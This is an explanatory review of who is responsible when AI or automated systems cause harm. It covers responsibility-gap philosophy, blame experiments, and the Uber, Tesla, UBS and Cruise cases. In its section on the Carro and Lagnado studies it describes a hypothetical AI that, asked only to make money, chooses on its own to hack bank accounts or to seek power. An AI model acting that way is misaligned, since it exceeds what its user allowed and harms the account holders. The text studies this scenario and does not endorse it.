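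Poor organisation can hide the people we should trace responsibility to. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. Ships had sailed with open doors before. Prosecutors charged seven of the ferry company's employees with manslaughter, but the case collapsed because communication inside the company was so bad that they couldn't prove the defendants knew about the earlier incidents. Tracing would then go further back, to whoever let communication get that bad.

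The further back we trace responsibility, the less people could foresee. A drunk driver knows fairly precisely what might happen that night, but a manager who buys an alert system knows only that it will make some mistakes, and may have no idea that one of them will ruin a particular customer. Tracing can also fail because the necessary abilities are split between people. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example, designers and managers have the technical ability to prevent accidents but lack the motivation, while drivers have the motivation but lack the skills. No one then meets the condition, so the culpability gap is real. Under the theory, this is a design fault to correct before the car goes on the road.

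A person can also be in control and still do wrong. A commander who uses a weapon because it can't distinguish soldiers from civilians has it under meaningful human control in this sense. We know whom to blame for the deaths, but the commander's control doesn't make them any less wrong.

### The case against responsibility gaps

Other writers think that the gaps don't exist, or that they matter less than Sparrow believes. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* gives the most direct reply to him, drawing on military practice. It argues that the chain of command already distributes responsibility among people at different levels, and that we can treat autonomous weapons as part of that chain. The weapons' creators and the military and civilian superiors who authorise their use can then be responsible for what the weapons do. Himmelreich likewise argues that people can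 be morally responsible because they are in command. He rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon causes harm.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose that a person of high enough standing could accept this responsibility in advance, even with no other causal connection to what the weapon later does. They call this "blank check" responsibility.

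In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new kinds of technology. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also concludes that autonomous AI causes no responsibility gap. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons rests on an incoherent assumption, and that such weapons are not wrong in principle.

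Königs is more cautious. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, he asks those who believe in such gaps to say more clearly when they occur and why we should worry about them. The second question is harder to answer, because we already accept that nobody is to blame when a bridge collapses even though everyone took reasonable care. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, think we can accept the same for AI if it reduces the overall risk, exposes no one to more danger than necessary, and fails as rarely as technology allows.

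In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face choices in which every option violates an important duty. Making such a choice can be a heavy burden, and delegating it to a machine may spare them some of that.

### Answering for a risk and being to blame for its result

Sparrow anticipated the argument from command. He accepts that an officer who sends out an unpredictable weapon takes a risk, and that someone has to answer for taking it. But the officer may have taken the risk for good reasons and on good evidence, and punishing the officer for a massacre goes further than asking the officer to justify the risk. If two officers send out identical weapons on the same evidence and only one weapon attacks prisoners, both took the same risk. We would have to accept moral luck to blame one for murder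 and the other for nothing.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a commander can be culpable if an unpredictable weapon unlawfully kills civilians, but they blame the conscious decision to deploy it, made by someone with enough knowledge and training to understand the danger. This seems the best way to reconcile the two sides. Blame then depends on whether that decision was reckless, and we can ask this about both officers, including the one whose weapon harmed nobody.

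A blank check gives an army someone to question and perhaps to punish, which is a form of role responsibility, but it doesn't close the culpability gap. A general who only signed a document has done nothing that deserves blame for the massacre. Punishing the general might satisfy the public and would give senior officers a reason to be careful about what they sign. But it would come close to what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call scapegoating, which is blaming someone who had no fair chance to prevent the harm.

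People can also be answerable for a harm without being at fault, under Honoré's idea of outcome responsibility. Designers, managers and operators might then all be answerable for the same loss. The practical difficulty with AI would be that too many people are answerable, and each could truthfully say that others should answer too.

The comparison with bridges is weaker than it looks because engineers largely agree on what reasonable care means for a bridge, while people are still arguing about what it means for AI, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out. They also object to leaving the safety threshold to technical experts, who may honestly believe they have done enough when the public would disagree. English courts similarly used to defer to doctors' opinions of other doctors, but have become less willing to.

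### Whether the human can still give reasons

Some researchers have recently examined whether a person who works with AI can still do what makes it sensible to hold anyone responsible. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describes responsibility partly as a practice of justifying ourselves to the people our actions affect. To take part in this practice, a human supervisor must understand how the system works, know the moral and legal issues in each decision, and have enough time to review the decision properly. If nobody can understand why an AI reached a conclusion, the supervisor can't justify that conclusion and can at best explain why people chose to use the AI.

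The operator in the override event meets these conditions fairly well. The operator knows the system's error rates and could explain that the reading of −1.5 was strong evidence of noise. By contrast, a loan officer who signs a refusal from an opaque scoring system may be able to say only that the score was low. The applicant then gets no more explanation than if the system had sent the refusal automatically, even though the officer's name is on the decision.

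Buddeberg also argues that everyone shares a responsibility to examine how AI is developed and used and whether the rules for it are just. Following the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, she says this shared responsibility does not exclude individual responsibility for particular actions, so in effect she too rejects the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount divided among people.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that some decisions require a human even if the AI is right and human experts agree with it. When someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for that person's dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision. Being able to blame someone for mistakes is only part of the reason. On this view, a judge who studies a case, reaches the same sentence as an AI and takes ownership of it has done something important, even though the sentence would have been the same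 without the judge. A measure of causal contribution could give this judge a very low score.

### Does a low causal contribution excuse?

Douer and Meyer worry about organisations that blame operators for decisions in which they had almost no part. Critics of the view that responsibility is divided like a pie reply that a person is not excused merely because the machine contributed much more. Champagne and Tonkens would hold a person responsible even if they contributed nothing beyond agreeing in advance to be responsible.

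Much of this conflict disappears when we ask why the contribution was low. Suppose two analysts each approve a fraudulent transfer that their system failed to flag, and both have average shares close to 0. One had ten seconds per transfer and a screen that showed only the system's verdict. The other had plenty of time and information but stopped reading the screen months ago. The first analyst has an excuse because she could not have done better, and responsibility traces back to whoever designed the job. The second could have done better and is at fault for contributing so little.

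Philosophers would still disagree about an analyst who understood the danger, was free to refuse, and added only a little to what the machine had already done. Zimmerman would hold this analyst as responsible for the loss as someone who had caused it alone, because he thinks causal contribution doesn't come in degrees. Philosophers who think it does would hold the analyst less responsible for the loss, though perhaps no less to blame for the approval, just as the assassin whose victim needed two bullets still meant to kill. The difference may matter most for compensation, which normally has to add up to the loss. A court that orders several parties to pay therefore has to divide a fixed total, even if responsibility itself isn't a share.

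## How people assign responsibility after one bad outcome

Juries, employers and newspaper readers decide who is responsible for a single event without calculating a share, a score or a degree. Psychologists have studied these judgments, mostly by describing a harm that involved both a human and a machine and asking people to rate how responsible each was. If people's judgments followed one of the measures, their ratings would change when that measure changed and otherwise stay the same.

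### When the human and the machine both fail

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine et al. (2020) gave participants stories about cars with two drivers, one who steers and one who watches and can take over. Each driver could be a human or a machine. A pedestrian died in every story, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death.

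In some stories, the first driver was on a safe course until the second took over and swerved into the pedestrian. Only the second driver had made a mistake, and participants blamed that driver far more, whether it was a human or a machine. In the first study, with 786 participants, making the mistake raised a driver's ratings by 64 points.

In other stories, the first driver headed straight for the pedestrian and the second didn't step in. Participants then rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine. A machine that was steering scored 57 when a human was watching and 68 when another machine was, although it did the same thing in both cars. Chockler and Halpern's formula would give each of these drivers a degree of responsibility of 1, because either driver could have saved the pedestrian.

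The difference between human and machine was about as large in a second study, but under 4 points when the car had to hit either one person or five. It was 11 points when the stories looked like real news articles, and less than 3 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. So the effect seems fairly dependable in direction but not in size. Awad and Levine also leave open why it occurs.

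Later researchers changed the situation. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 people about a car that drives itself well for a long time, then suddenly needs its driver to take over. (This is the engineer Niek Beckers, not the Beckers who defined moral responsibility in terms of causes and beliefs.) The driver fails to take over and the car crashes. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying attention, using the entertainment system or daydreaming.

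Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but this had no detectable effect on how much responsibility they assigned to the drivers. They rated the vehicle's responsibility about 65 points below the driver's, and the manufacturer's about 56 points below the driver's. Their judgment is partly defensible, since a driver who chooses to read the news has caused his own inability to avoid the crash, much like a drunk driver. But participants judged drivers whose minds had wandered much the same as those who had chosen to read. The experiment reduced drivers' ability only by distracting them, so it can't show how people would judge an attentive driver who had too little time to react.

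Control doesn't explain every result either. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) found in seven experiments with 2,668 people that participants held users of driverless cars more responsible for accidents than taxi passengers, though neither controls the car. People also don't always judge machines more leniently than humans. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that participants blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for mistakes.

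### When nobody knows who made the mistake

Investigators often know that a team made a mistake but not which member made it. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested this situation in four online studies with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. One member was always human, and the other was either a second human or an AI system. An internal audit then found the team responsible for a mistake, and participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how responsible the human was. The human was the participant in some versions and an employee in others.

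| Study and mistake | Human judged | Rating when paired with AI | Rating when paired with a human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discriminatory lending | Participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2: falsified financial information | Employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | Employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3: loans that clients couldn't afford | Participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
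| 4: discriminatory lending | Employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4: discriminatory lending | Participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

(The paper prints both 64.6 and 65.6 for the falsified information. The lower figure fits its other calculations.)

Participants assigned the human about 10 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI, even when they were judging themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that this is because people think of an AI as working within limits set by others, so they assume the human had the real choice. In the second study, participants did rate the human as more autonomous when the partner was an AI, but these ratings statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the overall 12.2-point difference, leaving more than half unexplained. Participants also rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to match.

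The researchers tested two other explanations. The first was that working with AI threatens people's sense of their own worth, so they claim responsibility to compensate. But participants with an AI partner didn't feel significantly more threatened, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility. The second was that people excuse AI because they think it has less of a mind. Participants did attribute less of a mind to the AI, but this didn't predict how they assigned responsibility.

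Nyilasy and colleagues argue that participants should have split responsibility evenly, because they had no reason to suspect either member of the team. That would be right if the question were only who had probably made the mistake. But "responsible" can also mean having a duty or deserving blame, and a human employee can have duties that software can't. In those senses, the more surprising result is that participants still assigned a large part of the responsibility to the AI.

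In the last three studies, the slider ran from one team member to the other, so assigning more responsibility to the human meant assigning less to the partner. Nobody could answer that both were fully responsible. These results therefore can't show whether people think of responsibility as a fixed total. The studies also covered only imaginary bank loans, and the researchers did not preregister their analyses (publicly commit to them in advance).

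### When the machine chooses the harm

People judge differently when they know who made which decision. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies that used a scenario in which someone hacks bank accounts and the victims lose money. Participants rated the human and the AI on separate scales, so they could give both a high rating. The first study had 50 participants, and each of the others had about 160.

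The stories differed in who set the goal and who chose the method. In a misuse case, the user tells the AI to hack the accounts. In a misalignment case, the user asks it only to make money and the AI chooses to hack, pursuing a harmless goal in a way the user didn't intend. The table gives average ratings from the second and third studies of how much each party caused the outcome.

| What happened | Human | AI |
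|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 82 | 62 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI decides to seek power and to hack | 48 | 78 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 84 | 56 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 93 | 27 |

Participants thought that whichever party had chosen the harmful method, human or AI, was the greater cause. But when one ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, they considered the human the greater cause in either role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human could refuse an order, while an AI has less freedom to do so. They too therefore explain the results by autonomy. This explanation could also reconcile the results with those of the lending experiments, where nobody knew who had chosen what.

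In the misuse case, participants also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each party. Their answers were almost the same, at 24 out of 100 without the human and 22 without the AI. Yet they rated the human 20 points higher than the AI as a cause and almost 40 points higher for blame. So a counterfactual test alone can't account for their judgements, even when it uses their own estimates.

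When Carro and Lagnado added to the story a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants rated the developer as a major cause and lowered their ratings of the user, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. Another version described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's rating as a cause then fell from 51 to 25, though the user had still only asked for money.

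Critics of the idea that responsibility is divided like a pie would say neither change should make the user less responsible. Participants seem to have divided it anyway, although the separate scales didn't require them to. The effect of splitting the AI also shows how much a description can matter, which was already a problem for causal models of one event. However, these results compare groups from different studies, and all five used variations on one story.

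### Feeling responsible with fewer options

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examined how responsible people feel after making decisions themselves. The 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone on ten short flights. On each flight something went wrong, such as bad weather, and they had seven seconds to choose what the drone should do. The screen always displayed six actions, but for some groups an AI blocked those it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from. Participants in every group could also reject all the actions, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

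Faas and colleagues found that participants with one permitted action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about the situation. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among participants with two, four and six options.

The average human share would follow a different pattern. Suppose that people choose evenly among the permitted actions and that each of the six actions occurs equally often overall. A new calculation with the ResQu formula then gives these shares:

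| Permitted actions | Human share | Felt responsibility in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | No significant difference from 4 or 2 |
| 4 | 77% | No significant difference from 6 or 2 |
| 2 | 39% | No significant difference from 6 or 4 |
| 1 | 0% | Lower than in every other group |

The share falls steadily, while the feeling of responsibility seems to depend mostly on whether there is any choice. In Douer and Meyer's study, by contrast, students' ratings closely followed their measured shares. But those students differed in how well they and their systems could detect defects, while the drone supervisors differed in how many options they had. People may notice how much they rely on a system and still not care whether it offers them two options or six.

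The drone supervisors didn't choose evenly, so their real shares may have differed less than the table suggests. With about 70 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed small differences in feeling.

Every action on the last flight led to a crash, so that everyone would experience at least one. Choosing a different one of the six actions would not have prevented that crash. Supervisors with several options couldn't know this, and some may have been thinking of crashes on earlier flights. Still, the result suggests that an employer could make staff feel more responsible by adding a second button that is no more useful than the first. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

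### Telling jurors how often the system is wrong

Mock trials can directly test whether an average, such as an AI's error rate, affects how people judge a single case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which the Brown psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 laypeople to judge two radiologists whose patients were suing them. One radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned its error rate. These are the results for the brain bleed.

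| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, with error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the proportion of the AI's all-clears that are wrong. Learning this rate reduced the proportion of participants who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein says people also had more sympathy for radiologists who contradicted the AI once they knew it made mistakes.

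An average can reasonably change a verdict in this way, as a new calculation for the override event illustrates. A juror who knows the system's real error rates should agree that rejecting the item was the better choice. A juror who imagines that 99% of alerts are correct would conclude from the same reading of −1.5 that the item had a 77% chance of being a signal, and that the operator should have accepted it.

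Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. This makes sense when a radiologist contradicts a correct AI, but it explains less when the AI also missed the bleed, because participants in that case already knew the AI had made a mistake. Perhaps being told how often the AI's all-clears are wrong made them think this bleed was hard to see.

Comparing jurors who were told an AI's error rate with jurors who weren't can't show whether they used the number or only needed reminding that AI makes mistakes. Researchers could find out by giving different jurors different rates. If jurors use the number, they should judge a radiologist who contradicted the AI much more leniently when told that it often raises false alarms than when told that it rarely does.

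A follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gave 282 people another case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had found. In one group's version, the radiologist examined the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other group's version, the radiologist examined it without AI and then again with it. About 75% of the first group sided with the patient, compared with 53% of the second.

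The final decision and the harm were the same in both versions. Participants apparently gave the radiologist credit for an extra look, although the reasonableness score doesn't measure how carefully someone gathered the evidence. They could instead have blamed the radiologist more for missing the bleed twice. The experiment did not investigate their reasons. Bernstein said in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that clinics will have to weigh the extra time needed to read each scan twice against the lower legal risk.

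Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked about reasonableness more directly in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They repeated and extended the experiment in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, which involved 2,000 US adults. In the new experiment, 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians read about a cancer patient who suffered harm after her doctor followed or rejected an AI's advice on her chemotherapy dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

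American laypeople rated doctors who gave the same dose about 0.4 points higher if the AI had recommended it. For the standard dose, the ratings were 5.45 with the AI's recommendation and 5.03 without it. For the non-standard dose, they were 5.16 and 4.74. This fits the reasonableness score, which treats good advice as evidence and following it as usually the better choice. German physicians gave significantly more credit for the AI's support only when the dose was non-standard.

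### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when we know everything the person knew when making it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey told students about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. Students rated this decision as better if they read that the man survived than if they read that he died. Students who were asked thought they should ignore the outcome, but it influenced them anyway.

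The operator in the override also took an 8% risk. If people judge that operator as the students judged the doctor, they will think worse of the decision after a loss, even though the reasonableness score stays at 1. Philosophers who believe in moral luck may accept that results affect how much blame someone deserves, but the students were rating the quality of a decision, and it is harder to defend letting luck affect that rating.

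Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once we know it happened. Baron and Hershey told the students that the risk was 8%, but real investigators usually have to estimate it. Suppose a reviewer who knows about the loss decides that the operator should have seen a 50% chance of a signal, instead of 8%. Accepting the item would then have been better by 5 points, so the reviewer would call the override unreasonable, using the right standard but too high a probability.

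A bank could reduce both biases by having someone who doesn't know the result review the decision. Telling the reviewer the true risk would help against hindsight bias, but the students were told the true risk and still judged by the outcome.

None of the experiments on AI described here included a matching case that ended well, so they don't measure outcome bias. In the lending experiments, participants split blame between the human and the AI in a similar way for falsifying clients' information and for mixing up file numbers. But they did this by moving a slider between the two team members, so participants who thought both deserved more blame for the more serious mistake couldn't express this.

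### From people's judgements to actual responsibility

Carro and Lagnado say they are describing how people judge causes, not recommending that people judge this way. They think these judgements matter to the law because courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm. Where jurors decide whether a radiologist was negligent, a pattern in their judgements helps predict who will have to pay. A hospital might therefore reduce its legal risk by having radiologists read scans twice, even if they still missed just as many bleeds.

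Ordinary people's judgements don't settle who is morally responsible, but philosophers can't dismiss them entirely, because their own arguments against dividing responsibility rely on readers' reactions to stories about assassins. How much trust a change in judgement deserves depends on what caused it. An error rate is relevant to whether someone was right to trust a system, so jurors who take it into account may be judging better. Describing one AI as two components gives no new information about what its user did, so a judgement that changes for this reason deserves less trust.

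Blaming a human more because their partner is an AI may be justified, even though it looks like prejudice if the AI did the same thing as a human partner. On most philosophical accounts, an AI can't share the moral responsibility as a human colleague can.

Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient towards carmakers when the driver and the car both fail, and suggest that regulators may need to set safety standards instead. Their experiments support the prediction that jurors will blame the car less. Whether this is too lenient also depends on what carmakers owe the public, which might include a duty to prevent failures that drivers can't be expected to catch.

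## What investigators and courts could reconstruct in real cases

Participants in the blame experiments read a short story that told them exactly what the human and the machine had done. Investigators of a real event have to work that out first. They often have detailed records of what the machine did but little evidence of what the person saw or believed.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's sensor data and a camera facing the driver's seat. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental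 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
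| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car gave no alert when the delay began. When the delay ended, preventing the collision would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed, and Uber hadn't designed the software to brake hard just to soften an impact.

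The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez had looked down for 34% of the driving time, and 23 times in the last three minutes.

Uber had alternatives too. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's engineers had it switched off whenever their own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The result also doesn't mean there was an 85% chance that she would have survived if the system had been left on, because nobody knows how likely each variation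 was.

This record is unusually complete, but the single-event measures still give odd results. Douer and Meyer set the human contribution to zero when the system alone decided, as it did here until the last fiftieth of a second. If we treat Vasquez's failure to intervene as her decision, her information share is still 0%, because she saw nothing and any estimate of the danger came from the lack of a warning from the system. Her reasonableness score is close to 1, because an operator who has no sign of danger has little reason to grab the wheel. The score could be much lower if we applied it to her decision to look away, so the result depends largely on which decision the investigator assesses.

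Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility fits the findings better. If the NTSB's estimate is right, watching the road would have prevented the death, so Vasquez has a degree of 1. Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's braking also has a degree of 1 if the simulations are right. Uber could probably have estimated the average human share from records of when operators took over, since its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. That average would not have shown whether Vasquez was watching the road that night.

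#### The plea and the decision not to charge Uber

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed, as did Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency doesn't assign blame, and federal law bars parties from using its accident reports as evidence in a civil claim for damages.

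The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so a prosecutor from another county, Sheila Polk, reviewed the case. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) concluded without explanation that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyer told the judge that Uber should share the blame, because putting her in the car without a second employee made a crash "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job was to keep her eyes on the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised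 probation for three years from 28 July 2023.

Endangerment is the crime of recklessly exposing someone to a serious risk, and a conviction doesn't require proof that the defendant caused a death. The plea therefore settled that Vasquez had taken a risk she shouldn't have, but no jury decided how far she was responsible for the death.

### Standards of proof and comparative fault

A criminal court would have needed proof beyond reasonable doubt that Vasquez caused the death. A civil court decides on the balance of probabilities, so it treats any claim that is more than 50% probable as fact.

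Douer and Meyer point out an awkward result of this rule. A claimant who has lost $100,000 gets the full amount if the probability that the defendant caused the loss is 51%, and nothing if it is 49%. The rule also works badly for harms that several people may have caused. Many courts therefore use comparative fault, under which a judge or jury divides the damages between the parties by percentage.

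These percentages are shares of fault, not probabilities. A jury first decides, on the balance of probabilities, whether each party's fault contributed to the harm, then divides up the fault. Jurors could assign a defective product a third of the fault for a crash whether they were 95% or 55% sure that it contributed.

### How a jury divided the fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which then struck two people, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo survived with severe injuries.

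McGee had set the cruise control to 45 mph, but data from the car showed that he had used the accelerator to speed up to 62 mph. He said he got no visual or audible warning, and the two sides disagreed about what the system should have done once he had overridden the set speed (CleanTechnica, 2025). According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians.

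The victims' lawyers argued that the car should have warned McGee and braked. Tesla told Fortune (2025) that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" and that a distracted driver had caused it. Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes her opinion as largely rejecting Tesla's theory that only the driver was to blame.

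In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The Express Tribune (2025) reported compensatory damages of $129 million, with Tesla's share about $42.6 million. It also reported $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant, so he owes nothing under this verdict.

#### What the 67% and the 33% measure

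The jurors set these percentages by judgment, not by a formula. They weighed how badly each party had behaved as well as how much each had contributed, and another jury might have divided the fault differently on the same evidence.

An information share would be a poor substitute. McGee was looking at the floor and, by his account, received no warning, so his share would be 0%. The measure counts only information that reached the driver, so it excludes the objects that Autopilot detected. His reasonableness score would depend on how likely he thought a collision was while he searched for his phone, and therefore on how much he trusted the car to brake by itself.

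McGee's degree of responsibility is easier to find. He could presumably have stopped if he had been watching the road, which gives him a degree of 1. Tesla's degree is also 1 if a better design would have prevented the crash, but Tesla argued that no driver-assistance system of this kind could have prevented it. The two degrees could therefore add up to 2, unlike the jury's percentages, which have to add up to 100.

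The same percentages of fault can also have different consequences depending on who sues. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. In most states, a driver who bore 67% of the fault would recover nothing from Tesla. The bystanders in this case were not at fault, so they can collect Tesla's full one-third share.

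#### The appeal

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the case as pending.

The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that campaigns for free enterprise, also filed a brief. Its *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the $200 million has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This treats Tesla's share of the fault as a measure of how bad its conduct was, but a company could behave terribly and still be assigned only a third of the fault because somebody else also behaved terribly. The foundation's other argument,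 that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, is more relevant to whether Tesla deserves punishment.

The share of fault assigned to a company may still affect the damages it owes. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. By a new calculation, that limit would be about $128 million. If the jury had assigned Tesla 67% of the fault instead of 33%, the limit would have been about $259 million, and the $200 million in punitive damages could have stood.

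### The warning that UBS missed

Douer and Meyer begin their 2023 paper with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion in 2011 through unauthorised trading by one trader in London. An inquiry found that the bank's risk and operations systems had issued a warning that nobody acted on. The chief executive and the two heads of the equities team resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning that turns out to be right.

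They suggest calculating the responsible employee's contribution from the system's rates of true and false alarms and from how well employees could detect fraud without it. We would also need the payoffs to judge whether ignoring the warning was reasonable. The public story includes none of these figures, nor does it include what the person who received the warning knew about the trader, how many other warnings came that day or how long there was to check each one.

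The next table uses invented numbers to illustrate how much the missing figures matter. It assumes that the system flags 90% of unauthorised trading and 1% of legitimate trading, that a proper check costs $5,000, and that checking always prevents the loss.

| Unauthorised trading before any warning | Probability after a warning | Expected loss prevented, if a typical case costs $100,000 | Expected loss prevented, if it costs $2 billion |
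|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | $890 | $18 million |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | $48,000 | $950 million |

Ignoring the warning is the better choice only if unauthorised trading is rare and a typical case is small. A reviewer who uses the $2 billion figure risks hindsight bias, since nobody knew the size of the loss when the warning came. But the French bank Société Générale had lost €4.9 billion to one trader in 2008, so a large bank had good reason to consider losses this large.

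Even with perfect data, the calculation wouldn't answer Douer and Meyer's question about the resignations, because it would apply to whoever dealt with the warning, and there is no sign that this was the chief executive. The case for his resignation rests on role responsibility and on earlier decisions about staffing, supervision and how warnings were handled.

### A driverless taxi in San Francisco

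Some events involve no operator. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Nobody at Cruise decided to move the car, so the human contribution is again zero by Douer and Meyer's method. But the earlier human choices are easy to identify. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after some kinds of collision, and engineers who examined the event for the company found that the software had mistaken this one for a side impact. If the car had stayed stopped, it would not have dragged the pedestrian, but it would still have run her over. An investigator therefore has to separate the two injuries, as the court in the *Anna C* case separated the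 collision from the sinking.

The reconstruction also depended on records that only Cruise had. In 2024, the company admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A measure of responsibility calculated from that report would have missed the part of the harm most clearly due to the car's design.

### Moral crumple zones

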